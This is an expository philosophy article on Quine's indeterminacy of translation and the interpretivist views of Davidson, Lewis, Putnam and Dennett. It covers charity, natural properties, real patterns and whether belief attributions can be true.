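Quine also had an argument that starts from physics. In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), he complained that readers had taken the rabbit example to be the basis of his view, and said the real ground was broader and deeper. He addressed the argument to people who already accept that two physical theories, A and B, could contradict each other and still fit all possible observations. For example, A could be Poincaré's account of space as infinite, and B his account of space as finite, with bodies that shrink as they approach its edge.

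A linguist now has to translate the work of a physicist whose language is unknown to her. She begins with his observation sentences, which she matches to English ones by their stimulus meanings. To go further she needs analytical hypotheses, which she tests mainly by whether they give the right results for the observation sentences. But A and B agree about everything observable, so she can't determine from the matched sentences whether the physicist believes A or B, just as she can't determine from her own observations which is true. Even if she accepts A herself, she can still translate him as believing either.

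According to Quine, the linguist could choose B for its simplicity if translating the foreigner as a believer in B gave shorter and more direct translations. If both translations were hopelessly cumbersome, she might decide that he believed neither theory, and perhaps had no coherent physics at all. But A and B might also fit about equally well, each with a few awkward passages in different places. Showing him new experiments would not help, since A and B agree about all of them. Asking him about theory would not help either, because she could translate his answers both ways. Her choice would then depend on which translation she happened to find first.

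The more of physics that observation leaves undecided, the more indeterminacy in translation follows. Someone who thinks observation leaves only the most abstract theories undecided has to accept indeterminacy only in translating those theories. Quine thought it also leaves ordinary statements about ordinary bodies undecided, so he expected indeterminacy in translating them too.

He called this "pressing from above", in contrast to "pressing from below", which starts from the indeterminacy of reference. Harman had supplied an example from below in which a whole sentence changes its truth value. Mathematicians can define numbers as sets in various ways. John von Neumann defined each number as the set of all smaller ones, so 5 = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and the sentence "3 is a member of 5" is true. Ernst Zermelo defined each number after zero as the set containing only the number before it, so 5 =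 {4} and the sentence is false. But Harman and Quine both recognised that the sentence has no clear truth value until somebody chooses a definition. An ordinary speaker presumably has no belief about it on which the two translations could differ.

The argument from physics shows that a linguist can't read off the foreigner's theory from his observation sentences. To conclude that there is no fact about which theory the foreigner holds, Quine also has to rule out that other facts about the foreigner settle it. He denied that the problem was one of "hidden facts" that brain physiology might uncover. He thought it reasonable to expect a distinct physical mechanism behind every genuinely distinct mental state, but not behind every distinction that people can draw in everyday talk about the mind. This gives us reason not to assume that facts about the foreigner's brain settle which theory he holds,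 but it doesn't show that they fail to settle it.

Kirk's objection concerns this gap. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, Quine faces a dilemma. If he assumes that the matched observation sentences are all the facts there are about translation, and that they leave several translations open, he has already assumed indeterminacy, and the part about physics adds nothing to his argument. If he doesn't assume this, some further fact may show that the foreigner believes A. It is hard to see how Quine could escape the dilemma without bringing back the premise that only dispositions count.

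M. C. Bradley defended Quine against an earlier version of Kirk's criticism. How well such a defence works depends partly on when two formulations, A and B, count as the same theory. If they are different theories whenever a sentence is true on one and false on the other, then a translator who attributes A to the foreigner really disagrees with one who attributes B. But Quine's later test ignores differences that reinterpreting the predicates would remove. By that test, some rival theories would count as the same theory, and some rival beliefs as the same belief. The later test therefore helps Kirk and puts the indeterminacy thesis itself at risk.

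Allen (2010), in *Can Theoretical Underdetermination support the Indeterminacy of Translation?*, notes that even Quine thought Kirk's counterexample worked. She argues that Quine never needed the contested claim that conflicting theories can fit all possible evidence, because a weaker, uncontroversial form of underdetermination is enough if it affects linguistics as well as physics. The translator of a foreign physicist knows neither what he believes nor what his words mean, and she can adjust her account of one to suit the other. This makes it easier to see where rival translations would come from. But under weak underdetermination there could still be a right answer that nobody has found yet, so Allen also seems to need a reason to think that no other fact could settle which translation is right.

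### Is physics really different?

Some critics challenged the contrast by asking what gives physics its facts. Richard Rorty argued in 1972 that even in physics, a fact of the matter involves little more than, in words that Grigoriev quotes, a "rational procedure for reaching agreement about what to assert". Linguists have such procedures too. They prefer simple translation manuals that make the speakers sound sensible, and they mostly agree about the results, so by Rorty's standard there is as much a fact of the matter about translation as about electrons.

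Quine would reply that agreement isn't enough, since people can agree on which side of the road to drive without discovering anything. For him, a fact requires a physical difference. Michael Friedman's criticism (1975) separated two claims that Quine tended to treat as one. The first is that a translator can't tell which manual is right, and the second is that no manual is uniquely right. Evidence about speech supports the first. To establish the second, Quine would have to show that the physical facts as a whole leave the choice open, and he discussed only those that show up in speech.

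Quine's argument may also be circular. If "fact" just means a physical difference, then all facts are physical by definition, and people who believe in irreducible facts about meaning have no reason to change their minds. If "fact" means something wider, Quine needs an argument that facts about meaning must be physical.

Roger Gibson raised a dilemma about physics. Suppose that A and B are complete theories of nature that fit all possible observations but contradict each other. Quine sometimes said that only one of them is true. But then one theory is true and the other false because of something that could never affect anyone's experience, which is hard to reconcile with his empiricism. At other times he was willing to call both true, by treating the words on which they conflict as different words with the same spelling. In that case, no fact favours one theory over the other, and physics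 is in the same position as translation.

Quine's best option is probably to say that only one of the two theories is true. Someone who has adopted A will call B false without needing special evidence against it, because there is no neutral standpoint from which to treat the two alike. But a linguist who has adopted a translation manual could call its rivals false for the same reason. To explain why she may not, Quine has to say that theory A describes everything there is, while her manual adds nothing to that description. This is again the premise that nothing in nature besides speech dispositions bears on translation.

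Moore argues in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* that Quine can't keep the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy while rejecting the one between analytic and synthetic truths. Analytic truths, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", are supposed to be true because of their meaning alone, while synthetic truths, such as "All bachelors are less than ten feet tall", also depend on how the world is. Quine rejected this distinction in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He thought that meaning and fact both help to make sentences true, but that nobody can separate their contributions sentence by sentence.

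If nothing decides between two manuals, linguists who adopt one can only say that those who adopt the other mean something different by words such as "denotes". But philosophers used to call a sentence analytic if people could reject it only by changing its meaning.

Moore generalises this into a definition. He calls an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence of the language an evaluation. A true sentence is analytic if every evaluation that makes it false is physically equivalent to one that makes it true, and synthetic otherwise. Suppose that on one evaluation "bachelor" applies to all misogynists, including a few who are married, so that "All bachelors are unmarried" is false. Someone could describe the same physical world using "bachelor" for unmarried men, and the sentence would be true again. On another evaluation, space has a strange geometry and things grow rapidly as they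 move away from the earth, so that bachelors in aeroplanes are more than ten feet tall. It seems that nobody could describe that world while keeping "All bachelors are less than ten feet tall" true. Moore claims only that the definition captures the traditional distinction, not that he has proved the first sentence analytic and the second synthetic.

The definition depends on physical equivalence being stricter than empirical equivalence but looser than identity. If the definition used empirical equivalence instead, Quine's own view of evidence would make every true sentence analytic, and if it used identity, none would be. Anyone who distinguishes underdetermination from indeterminacy already accepts that physical equivalence lies between the two. Moore's argument is a serious problem for Quine, but a philosopher who accepts analytic truths can accept the argument and still believe in indeterminacy.

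### The speaker's own case

John Searle argued in 1987 that Quine's conclusion becomes incredible when people apply it to themselves. Searle knows that when he says "rabbit" he means rabbit, and not rabbit stage or undetached rabbit part, and he doesn't learn this by watching his own behaviour. If behaviourism implies that there is no difference between these meanings, he takes that as a reason to reject behaviourism. He adds that readers can follow Quine's example only because they already understand how the three meanings differ.

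Quine had accepted that indeterminacy applies even to one's own language, so he could not set Searle's case aside. He could say that "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" is true in English, but this doesn't answer Searle, because the sentence is true however one interprets "rabbit".

Dagfinn Føllesdal, one of Quine's main defenders, replied that language is public, and that people learn it and use it to communicate on the basis of evidence they share. Whatever goes on in Searle's mind when he says "rabbit", his listeners could not have used it to learn the word from him, so it can't fix the word's meaning in English. Føllesdal relies on the same point about learning as Quine, and he does not deny that people have experiences and thoughts.

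The reply seems right about English, but Searle's claim is about what he himself means. If his thought is definitely about rabbits, then the public evidence doesn't settle a fact about one of his beliefs, even if the English word is indeterminate. Føllesdal's point doesn't rule this out. Still, Searle's confidence is weaker evidence than it seems. He accepts the sentence "I mean rabbits" and rejects "I mean rabbit parts", but anyone with his dispositions would do the same, and the rival interpretations are designed to fit those dispositions. He needs a reason to think that his experience does more than accompany the words.

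### What a further fact would change

If facts besides speech dispositions do bear on interpretation, some cases would be merely underdetermined by behaviour rather than indeterminate. How many depends on the kind of fact.

Brain states are the most obvious candidate, and Quine had no objection to them, since he took beliefs to be states of the nervous system. Suppose that the foreign physicist's brain does its calculations with a model of infinite space. This would be a good reason to say that he believes A, even though he would speak in the same way if he believed B. But someone has to establish that the brain state is a model of infinite space rather than of a finite space with shrinking bodies. If both descriptions fit everything the state does, the same question arises about his brain state as about his speech.

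Causal history would settle different cases. People started using the name "Hazel" because of a rabbit, not a dog, so a theory that ties reference to causes rules out the reshuffled interpretation. The theory helps less with rabbit parts, because whenever a rabbit causes somebody to say "gavagai", its parts and stages are involved too. It would have to add that whole rabbits are in some way more natural things to talk about. Causal history may not help the physicist at all, because he and his instruments have been in contact with the same space whichever theory he believes.

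Allen mentions that Panu Raatikainen tries to avoid indeterminacy by holding that what words mean depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. She is doubtful about how much indeterminacy this can remove. Hilary Putnam, who helped to develop that view, told her that he meant it to be independent of whether the world divides objectively into natural kinds. If the world doesn't divide that way, the surroundings alone may not pick out one meaning.

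If conscious experience helps determine what someone means, then Searle is right about his own case, and behaviour merely underdetermines what he means by "rabbit". Other people still couldn't check this directly, and could only assume that his experience resembles theirs when he talks as they do. It is also unclear which differences in belief come with a difference in experience. Thinking of a rabbit as a whole animal may feel a particular way, but few physicists would say that believing in infinite space feels different from believing in a finite space where everything shrinks.

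Someone might refuse to count any of these facts because they think such facts could not settle what a word denotes. Moore suggests asking this person how sure they are that there is any truth about denotation, since the word "denotes" might be incoherent.

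## If beliefs are whatever best interprets behaviour, how much is left open?

Quine's critics looked for facts besides behaviour that could make one interpretation right. Interpretivists can appeal instead to the standards for a good interpretation. On their view, to have a belief is to be best interpreted as having it, so these standards help to settle what a person believes, and stricter standards rule out more rival interpretations. Davidson, Dennett and the American philosopher David Lewis all accepted some version of this view, but they disagreed about how many interpretations would meet the standards.

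### Solving for belief and meaning together

In what Davidson called radical interpretation, the interpreter knows as little at the start as Quine's linguist. She builds a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true, rather than pairing foreign sentences with English ones. For a German speaker, the theory should imply that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. The speaker can form endlessly many sentences, so the theory has to derive their truth conditions from a finite stock of words and rules for combining them.

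The interpreter's evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. Davidson thought she could often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true before she knows what it means. She might notice, for example, that a speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him and not otherwise.

But people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means in their language and partly because of what they believe. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe the resulting circle in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. The interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what he means, and needs to know what he means to work out what he believes. It is like solving x + y = 10, where any value of x works if y changes to match.

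The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Suppose a woman looks at an emerald and says, "That emerald is blue." She often applies "blue" to things that most people call green. An interpreter can explain her remark in two ways:

| | She uses the word unusually | She has a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| What she means by "blue" | green | blue |
| What she believes about the emerald | It is green. | It is blue. |
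| Whether her remark is true | true | false |

Suppose a speaker holds the sentence "Emeralds are blue" true. She may falsely believe that emeralds are blue, or she may use "blue" to mean green. An interpreter can look at how she uses the word elsewhere. If she calls grass "green", she has probably made a mistake about emeralds. If she calls grass, limes and frogs "blue" too, an interpreter who keeps the false-belief account must say she is wrong about all of them. Davidson thought an interpreter could do so, and that nothing in the world would show which account was right as long as the interpreter used the same one throughout.

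### What charity excludes

Davidson broke the circle by holding belief constant while working out meaning. Under his principle of charity, an interpreter assumes that speakers are largely rational and that most of their beliefs are true, judged by what she takes to be true. When a man says "Es regnet" in the rain, she takes him to believe that it is raining, which gives her a first guess at what the sentence means.

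The principle of charity rules out an interpretation on which "Es regnet" means that it is dry and the speaker is always wrong about the weather. It still allows for some false beliefs, because the aim is to make speakers intelligible, and attributing a false belief sometimes does that better than attributing a true one. If someone has seen emeralds only under a lamp that distorts their colour, a mistaken belief about their colour would be easier to understand than a correct one.

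A theory can match true sentences with true sentences and still get their meanings wrong. "Der Schnee ist weiss" and "Grass is green" are both true, so a theory that gave the German sentence the truth condition that grass is green would get its truth value right. The interpreter can reject this theory because German speakers also use "Schnee" in other sentences, and they use it when there is snow around.

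Colin McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, attacks the principle itself. He argues that if interpretation had to be charitable, traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would not arise, which he finds absurd because they plainly do. He would have the interpreter attribute perceptual experiences first, and beliefs and meanings only afterwards. In the emerald case, she would begin with how the stone looks to the woman. That seems sensible, but the interpreter needs some way to find out how it looks, and she can't learn this from the woman's use of colour words without assuming what they mean.

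Davidson held that interpretations which pass every test equally well are equally correct. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, traces this to the claim that there are no facts about meaning beyond those a radical interpreter's evidence can settle. Davidson's reason was that meaning is essentially public. According to Gross, Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig tried and failed to reconstruct a persuasive argument for the claim. Gross suggests that experiments on language processing and studies of the brain may provide evidence about meaning that a radical interpreter doesn't have. If they do, two theories could both fit everything a speaker holds true even though only one is right.

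### Rival interpretations and temperature scales

Unlike Quine, Davidson did not conclude from indeterminacy that there are no facts about meaning. He compared rival interpretations to different scales for measuring the same thing. *A Defense of Derangement* (Pietroski, 1994) quotes Davidson's example of a person who values three options at 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying each number by 15 and subtracting 32 gives −17, −2 and +13, which would do just as well. Both sets put the options in the same order, with the middle option exactly halfway between the others. If only these relations matter, choosing between the two sets is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

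Pietroski argues that temperature is real even though several scales measure it correctly. Similarly, two theories of what a speaker's sentences mean could both correctly describe a single ability to speak and understand.

The comparison with temperature scales is less convincing when nobody knows how to convert one interpretation into the other. We convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. The proxy function is a similar rule for the reshuffled names, but nobody has a general rule for converting between rival translations that differ in what whole sentences say. Without one, it is hard to show that both translations describe the same state of mind.

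A rule may not be enough either. In the emerald case, an interpreter can easily write one that replaces "green" with "blue" in the account of what the woman means and believes. But an interpreter who speaks English knows that being green is different from being blue. Gross reports Lepore and Ludwig's objection that Davidson makes interpreters treat sentences of their own language as equivalent when they know the sentences aren't. "She believes that the emerald is blue" already has a meaning, unlike the number 32, which doesn't describe a temperature until somebody names a scale.

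Davidson could reply that an attribution of belief is also incomplete until the interpreter says which scheme she is using, but that is a surprising claim about ordinary English. *Measuring the Mental*, an article on the comparison, concludes that indeterminacy of meaning results largely from indeterminacy about what is rational. If so, part of the interpreter's difficulty is deciding which mistakes a reasonable person would make, a problem that doesn't arise in reading a thermometer.

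### Lewis's constraints

Lewis thought Davidson's interpreter used too few constraints. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his movements, his brain, his history and what would happen to him in other circumstances. She has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine these things, and how much they leave undetermined, rather than how a real investigator could find them out.

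He proposed six constraints on a correct interpretation:

| Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for his evidence and upbringing. |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. |
| Truthfulness | He tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects the same of the people he talks to. |
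| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of his sentences. |
| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a reason to hide them. |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether the interpreter expresses them in his language or in hers. |

Rationalization alone excludes very few interpretations. Ana's carrying an umbrella makes sense if she wants to stay dry and thinks it will help, but also if she wants a meteorite to hit her and thinks umbrellas attract meteorites. Charity excludes the second interpretation because nothing in her life has given her a reason to believe that about umbrellas.

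Lewis's version of charity takes account of how people come by their beliefs. He requires a common method of learning from experience that would lead both the interpreter and Karl, the person being interpreted, to roughly the beliefs each has, given their own evidence. Similarly, a common set of basic values should produce roughly the desires each has, given their beliefs. The match is only approximate because upbringing can also affect people's values and methods. For example, Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel.

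Lewis thought Davidson relied too much on language and too little on what people do apart from talking. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from Karl's evidence and all his behaviour, treating speech at this stage as one more kind of behaviour. The principles of Truthfulness and Generativity would then settle what Karl's words mean.

This order matters in the emerald case. Suppose the woman has normal eyesight, has handled emeralds in daylight and matches them with leaves when she sorts things by colour. Charity and Rationalization then support attributing to her the belief that emeralds are green. If she is also trying to speak truthfully, she must mean green by "blue". The account on which she is mistaken about every green thing now fits the constraints less well. Lewis suspected that this might happen often, and that Davidson's problem might be severely indeterminate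 only because it left out some of the constraints.

He expected some indeterminacy to remain. He accepted that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't settle the meanings of the words in them, and thought it hopeless to deny this given Quine's examples. He also accepted that some people fit no interpretation perfectly. A compulsive thief may have such confused desires that one interpretation makes better sense of his actions and another of his values. Different ways of balancing the constraints would then favour different interpretations.

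But Lewis denied that two interpretations could both satisfy all the constraints perfectly and still disagree about beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of sentences. He had seen no convincing example. He said that if anyone proved his constraints allowed such a pair, they would only have proved that some constraint was missing.

This was a statement of faith, and he labelled it "Credo". It makes his optimism hard to refute, but he allowed new constraints only if they were common-sense platitudes about people, because using scientific discoveries would change the subject. If no such platitude distinguishes between two interpretations, Lewis has no obvious way to exclude either.

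Lewis also changed his mind about considering Karl in isolation. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983) compares people to mass-produced calculators in which a certain physical state stores a certain number. If a defect in one calculator stops the state from playing its usual role, people still say that the calculator has that number in its memory, because that is what the state is for in calculators of its kind. Similarly, Karl's state might be the belief that he is a fool because of the role it plays in most people. On this view, the correct scheme of interpretation is the one that does best for Karl's kind as a whole. Lewis conceded that several schemes might tie, and that it might be unclear which kind Karl belongs to. In either case, Karl's beliefs would be indeterminate wherever the leading schemes disagreed.

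### Putnam's argument and natural properties

Putnam gave an argument for a much more radical indeterminacy of reference. It targets global descriptivism, the view that words refer to whatever the best interpretation assigns to them. The best interpretation, on this view, makes as much as possible of people's overall theory of the world true. Williams notes that Lewis called this their "total theory", meaning all the sentences ordinary speakers accept.

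It is too easy to make a theory true by choosing what its words refer to. Suppose a theory says that exactly three things exist, that one is a ghost and that it haunts one of the others. Take a world that contains only a stone, a tree and a river. If "ghost" applies to the stone and "haunts" to the relation between the stone and the tree, the whole theory is true. Any consistent theory can be made true this way if the world contains the right number of things. Permuting names keeps true sentences true under different interpretations, but Putnam's construction can also make a theory true that seems to describe a completely different world.

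Putnam applied this to an ideal theory, one that is consistent, complete and in agreement with every observation. People who believe the world is independent of human minds would normally say that even an ideal theory could be false. Putnam replied that some interpretation will make it true. His opponents might add that words refer only to things that cause people to use them. But Putnam thought this just adds another sentence to the theory, and that its words, including "cause", need interpreting too. He thought the same applied to every further constraint.

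Lewis rejected that last step. If reference depends on causes, an interpretation has to respect the actual causes, not just make the sentence "Reference depends on causes" come out true. He proposed such a constraint in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) and "Putnam's Paradox" (1984). In his view, some properties are more natural than others, because the things that have them really resemble one another. Among the interpretations that fit what people say and do, the correct one assigns the more natural properties.

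In one version of Nelson Goodman's example, something is "grue" if it is green up to a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "Emeralds are green" and "Emeralds are grue", so speakers' use of "green" up to then fits both meanings. On Lewis's view, they mean green, because grue things are not all of a kind in the way that bits of gold are. The same constraint applies to beliefs. An interpreter should take people to expect future emeralds to be green, even if she could make their behaviour fit the expectation that they will be grue by attributing sufficiently strange desires to them.

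It is unclear where naturalness comes from or why it should affect thought. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis was prepared to accept as a basic fact that certain properties are perfectly natural. Critics asked why a person's beliefs should be about natural properties if nothing in their reasons or behaviour favours those properties.

Ranking properties by naturalness is also difficult. Lewis suggested that a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones, which he thought physics would identify. A definition of "rabbit" in terms of particles would be enormously long. Williams argued in "Eligibility and Inscrutability" (2007) that this severely limits Lewis's answer, because some bizarre interpretations have shorter definitions than the ordinary one. Moral words are also a problem, because two communities that disagree about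 which acts are wrong seem to be talking about the same thing, yet wrongness doesn't seem to be a natural property in the way that charge and mass are.

Williams developed an alternative in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). He kept the idea that a person's beliefs and desires are those that the best interpretation assigns, but argued that the best interpretation makes the person as reasonable as possible. Being reasonable includes believing what one's evidence supports and acting as one has reason to act, as well as being consistent. To avoid assuming what he wants to explain, Williams first uses the biological functions of perception and action to say what evidence people receive and what they are trying to do.

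On this account, people believe that emeralds are green because that is the reasonable conclusion to draw from seeing many green emeralds, while concluding that they are grue would be unreasonable. Lewis's preference for natural properties then follows, at least in cases like this, from the standards of good reasoning. The account also makes it easier to include wrongness. If people blame others for the acts to which they apply a concept, then on the interpretation that makes this blame reasonable, the concept is about wrongness.

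This seems better than treating naturalness as a brute fact, since it explains why the grue interpretation is bad. But it relies on facts about what people ought to believe and do. Where two conclusions would be equally reasonable, the account leaves the choice between them open.

### Dennett's patterns and his crossword

Dennett was much more comfortable with ties between interpretations. He thought that people can predict how something will behave in three ways. They can use physics, as they do for a pot on a stove. They can ask what it is designed to do, as they do for an alarm clock. Or they can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. For him, a believer is anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict this way.

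He denied that this makes beliefs imaginary. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing them. Suppose someone records whether Ana takes her umbrella on each of 100 days. A plain list needs 100 yes-or-no answers, or 100 bits. If the rule "She takes it on grey mornings" is right on all but ten days, the record can instead state the rule and identify the ten exceptions. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten days out of 100, so identifying them takes about 44 bits. The rule saves a good deal of space as long as it is short.

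Another rule, "She takes it when she has a meeting", might also be right on all but ten days, with different exceptions. One observer says that Ana expects rain when the sky is grey, and the other that she wants to look prepared at work. They have found different patterns, both of them real. Observing her for more days might favour one observer, but if the two rules keep making equally many mistakes, Dennett sees no further fact about which belief lies behind her behaviour.

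In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), Dennett illustrated this with a crossword of four rows and four columns that has two complete solutions:

| Clue | One solution | The other solution |
|---|---|---|
| Across: dirty stuff | SLOP | SMUT |
| Across: a great human need | LOVE | HOPE |
| Across: to make smooth | EVEN | IRON |
| Across: a film actor | DERN | PENN |
| Down: a vehicle that depends on water | SLED | SHIP |
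| Down: something people usually want | LOVE | MORE |
| Down: just above | OVER | UPON |
| Down: a US state, abbreviated | PENN | TENN |

Dennett designed the crossword to have two solutions, so neither is the real one. Someone who fills in one has no reason to suspect there is another, because every answer fits. But the clues are rather loose and the puzzle is tiny. A full-sized crossword with two complete solutions would be extremely hard to make. Dennett concluded that ties between interpretations are possible in principle but will hardly ever occur in practice.

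Darmstadter (1974), in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, gave a reason to think that the need to predict people would remove some ties between interpretations. He assumed that each belief is a kind of brain state. If two people accept the same sentence when their brains are in different states, each will mispredict the other, because people predict others partly by imagining what they would do if they accepted the same sentences. Darmstadter expected such people gradually to come to understand the language the same way. He thought bilinguals would also come to share one way of translating, since otherwise they couldn't combine what a person says in both languages to predict what she will do.

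He admitted that his arguments did not prove this. He also thought that neither translation is the real one before the bilinguals agree, so their agreement would create an answer rather than discover one. If two interpretations predict exactly the same actions, the need to predict gives no reason to prefer either.

### Why a long message has one solution

Dennett also compared interpretation to breaking a code. If a code-breaker finds a key that turns a long message into sensible English, she can be almost certain that no other key would do so.

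In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × 24 × ... × 1), or about 4 × 10²⁶. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 88, so identifying the right key takes about 88 bits of information.

The message supplies this information because most strings of letters are not English. If all strings were equally likely, each letter would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. In English, people can often guess the next letter, so each letter carries only about 1.5 bits. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of English. Each additional letter of the message cuts the chance that a wrong key produces sensible text by a factor of about 2^3.2, or 9.

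For a message of n letters, the expected number of wrong keys that produce sensible English is therefore about 2^(88 − 3.2n):

- With 10 letters, it is 2⁵⁶, or nearly 10¹⁷.
- With 28 letters, it is less than one, because 28 × 3.2 is just over 88.
- With 40 letters, it is about one in a trillion.

So about 28 letters, roughly the length of "Ana often takes an umbrella along", are enough to fix the key. (The message doesn't reveal what the cipher does to letters that don't occur in it, but this doesn't affect how it reads.) The mathematician Claude Shannon developed this kind of calculation in the 1940s.

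A wrong cipher key can fit a short message by luck, but this becomes less likely as the message gets longer. If rival interpretations of behaviour were like wrong keys, they would be little cause for worry, because a human life provides far more behaviour than the equivalent of 28 letters.

The rival interpretations that Quine and Putnam described fit the evidence systematically rather than by luck. Suppose someone records coin tosses as a string of Hs and Ts, and may have swapped the two letters to disguise the results. Any string of Hs and Ts is a possible record of coin tosses, so the redundancy is zero. Swapping the letters always turns one possible record into another, so a reader can't tell whether they are the right way round, even after ten million tosses.

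The same is true of any two interpretations that satisfy every constraint when applied to everything an agent would do. More data can rule out a rival interpretation only if it predicts different behaviour. Ruling out the others requires a new constraint, such as Lewis's preference for natural properties or Williams's standard of reasonableness.

The person who recorded the coin tosses in the cipher either swapped the letters or didn't, so the reader's problem is merely underdetermined, even if nobody can ever solve it. But if interpretivism is right, there is no fact about what Ana believes beyond what best interprets her behaviour. When interpretations tie for best, what she believes is therefore indeterminate where they differ.

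### Part of what belief is, or a rule of method?

An interpreter who prefers simple and charitable interpretations could be applying a standard that is part of what it is to have a belief, or following a rule of thumb that helps her guess well. Quine was describing a rule of thumb when he said that linguists prefer to match a short word to a whole, conspicuous object. Lewis meant his constraints to be part of the concept of belief, so for him something counts as a person's system of beliefs, desires and meanings only if it more or less conforms to them.

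Suppose that the two accounts of the woman with the emerald both fit everything she would ever do, but the one on which she believes the emerald is green is more charitable. If charity is part of what belief is, that account is correct because it is more charitable, and an interpreter who says otherwise is mistaken. Her behaviour and the standard of charity together then settle what she believes, though her behaviour alone does not.

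If charity is only a rule of method, whether the woman's belief is indeterminate depends on whether something else makes one account of it right. A representationalist would say that an internal state does. In that case the charitable account could be wrong, and her behaviour merely underdetermines what she believes. If nothing else makes one account right, what she believes is indeterminate. Charity then only tells the interpreter which account to use, and someone who used the other would be harder to talk to but not mistaken.

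So Lewis and Quine could agree about every interpretation an actual linguist would choose and still disagree about whether the linguist had discovered what the speaker believes. It is hard to say what would settle this. Lewis was inclined to claim that his constraints are analytic, meaning that they are true because of what "belief" means. He did not insist on this, because whether any truths are analytic depends on how determinate meaning is, which was the question he was trying to answer.

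Some constraints on interpretation are more plausibly part of what belief is than others. If an interpretation assigns a woman states that have nothing to do with her evidence or her actions, it is doubtful that those states are beliefs. Rationalization and some form of charity therefore seem hard to give up. It is much less obvious that someone who thought in terms of grue would have no beliefs, or that a person's beliefs must fit the simplest available theory. Indeterminacy remains a serious possibility for the interpretations that only these weaker constraints exclude.

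## Can a belief attribution be true if interpretation is indeterminate?

Suppose two interpretations of a person fit all the facts about her, meet every standard for a good interpretation, and still disagree about what she believes. A sceptic can use this possibility to argue that nobody believes anything:

1. A belief has a definite content. In other words, there is something in particular that the believer takes to be true.
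2. Nothing fixes a definite content for any of a person's states.
3. So nobody has beliefs.

Lewis would have rejected the second premise because he thought his constraints settle what people believe. Searle would have rejected it too, at least in his own case. Even someone who accepts indeterminacy can doubt the premise, because rival interpretations can still agree about a great deal. Two interpretations of Ana may differ over how likely she considers rain but agree that she thinks umbrellas keep it off. Quine himself thought that sentences about visible things have a right translation, at least roughly. The sceptic needs rival interpretations that disagree about everything a person believes, and the arguments for indeterminacy don't show that there are any.

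### Three claims about translation

Martin and Smith (1974), in *On the Nature and Relevance of Indeterminacy*, distinguish three claims that Quine makes about translation. Each has a different consequence for belief:

| Claim | Consequence for belief |
|---|---|
| All possible evidence supports more than one translation equally well. | One account of what a speaker believes may still be right, even if nobody can find out which. |
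| A translation is correct only relative to a manual. | A belief attribution can be true relative to a manual. |
| There is no correct translation at all, because there is nothing for a translation to get right or wrong. | No belief attribution that depends on translation is correct. |

Martin and Smith use the word "indeterminacy" for the claim about evidence, although that claim is compatible with mere underdetermination. They read Quine as inferring that there is no uniquely correct translation because this would best explain why nobody could ever identify one. They object, much as Chomsky does, that the same reasoning would lead us to deny that atoms exist. They conclude that Quine's real complaint about meanings is that they explain nothing, and that indeterminacy is "something of a red herring".

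If Martin and Smith are right, a defender of meanings should look for evidence that people have one set of mental structures rather than another. They mention experiments by Jerry Fodor and Thomas Bever, who played a click while people listened to a sentence. The listeners tended to hear the click closer to a break between phrases than it was, which suggests they were dividing the sentence into those phrases.

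Beliefs can also exist if attributions are true only relative to a translation manual. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, but motion is still real. Similarly, it could be true relative to one manual that a speaker believes in reincarnation, and false relative to another, so two linguists using different manuals could seem to disagree about him and both be right.

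This is a surprising account of what the linguists are saying, since neither of them mentions a manual. But it makes little practical difference to them, because if both manuals fit everything the speaker would ever do, the linguists will agree about whether he would eat a rabbit or bury it.

Only the claim that there is no correct translation threatens to remove beliefs, and it is much stronger than the claim that nothing decides between two particular manuals. The facts can fail to decide between two manuals and still rule out others, as in Moore's example of the helicopters. A translation can then be wrong, so that failure gives the sceptic no reason to say that every translation is baseless.

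### Quine's double standard

Quine did not accept the sceptic's conclusion. He applied a stricter standard to science than to everyday talk. In daily life, people can go on saying what others believe, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought most such statements are factual. But he left them out of what he called regimented theory, an idealised statement of our best knowledge in the clearest and simplest logical form.

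Part of Quine's reason was logical. In regimented theory, replacing one name for a thing with another never turns a truth into a falsehood. Belief reports break this rule. If Mary is the Dean, Tom may believe that the Dean sings well without believing that Mary does, because he may not know that she is the Dean. Quine's view that belief relates a person to a sentence solves this problem, because "The Dean sings well" and "Mary sings well" are different sentences, and Tom can be related to one and not the other.

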